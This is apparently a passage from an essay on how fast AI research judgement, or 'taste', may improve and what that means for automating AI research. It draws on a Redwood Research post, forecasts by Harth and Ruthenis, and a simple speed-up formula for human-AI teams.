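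The third row is based on the Redwood Research post's claim that taste outside heavily trained domains improves mostly through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The post's guess is that this progress is two to three times slower than AI progress as a whole. Applying that slowdown to the guess of five hours for typical engineering gives dates on either side of Harth's cut-off of early 2035. His forecast can therefore hold even if judgement keeps improving, as long as it does so at a fraction of the speed of AI progress as a whole.

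But if judgement responds to training, it is odd to assume that progress will be slow and constant. DeepSeek built a capable judge of proofs in one project once it had experts' grades, and Wen and colleagues needed only 6,000 labelled pairs of ideas. Progress would come in jumps, one field at a time, starting where labels are easiest to collect. A field would seem to make little progress until somebody trained a good assessor for it, and might then change within months because models could already produce the ideas.

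According to the Redwood Research post, AI seems at least several years away from matching the taste of top human experts at the current rate of progress. Its author nevertheless raised the estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. One reason is that much AI research doesn't need exceptional taste, so AIs that are very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could still speed it up a great deal.

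If judgement does stall without an answer key, people would still have to choose directions and decide what results mean. Harth himself thought that teams of people and AI might outperform either alone for a long time. How much faster such a team could work depends on the share $j$ of the work that only people can do and on how many times faster, $k$, the AI does the rest:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{j+(1-j)/k}$$

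If human judgement takes up 20% of a project and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't make it go more than five times as fast. Ruthenis guessed that making engineers ten times as productive might double the pace of AI research, which corresponds to a human share of about 44%.

These limits depend on the human share staying fixed, but cheap experiments could reduce it. A researcher who can test only one idea in twenty needs good taste to choose it. If AI makes experiments cheap enough to test all twenty, the researcher can choose mostly by looking at the results. Redwood Research thinks that extremely strong performance on easily checked tasks could speed up AI research in roughly this way, by allowing many small experiments. The approach fails where each trial is expensive, as with training a full-sized model, or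 where no experiment could settle the question.
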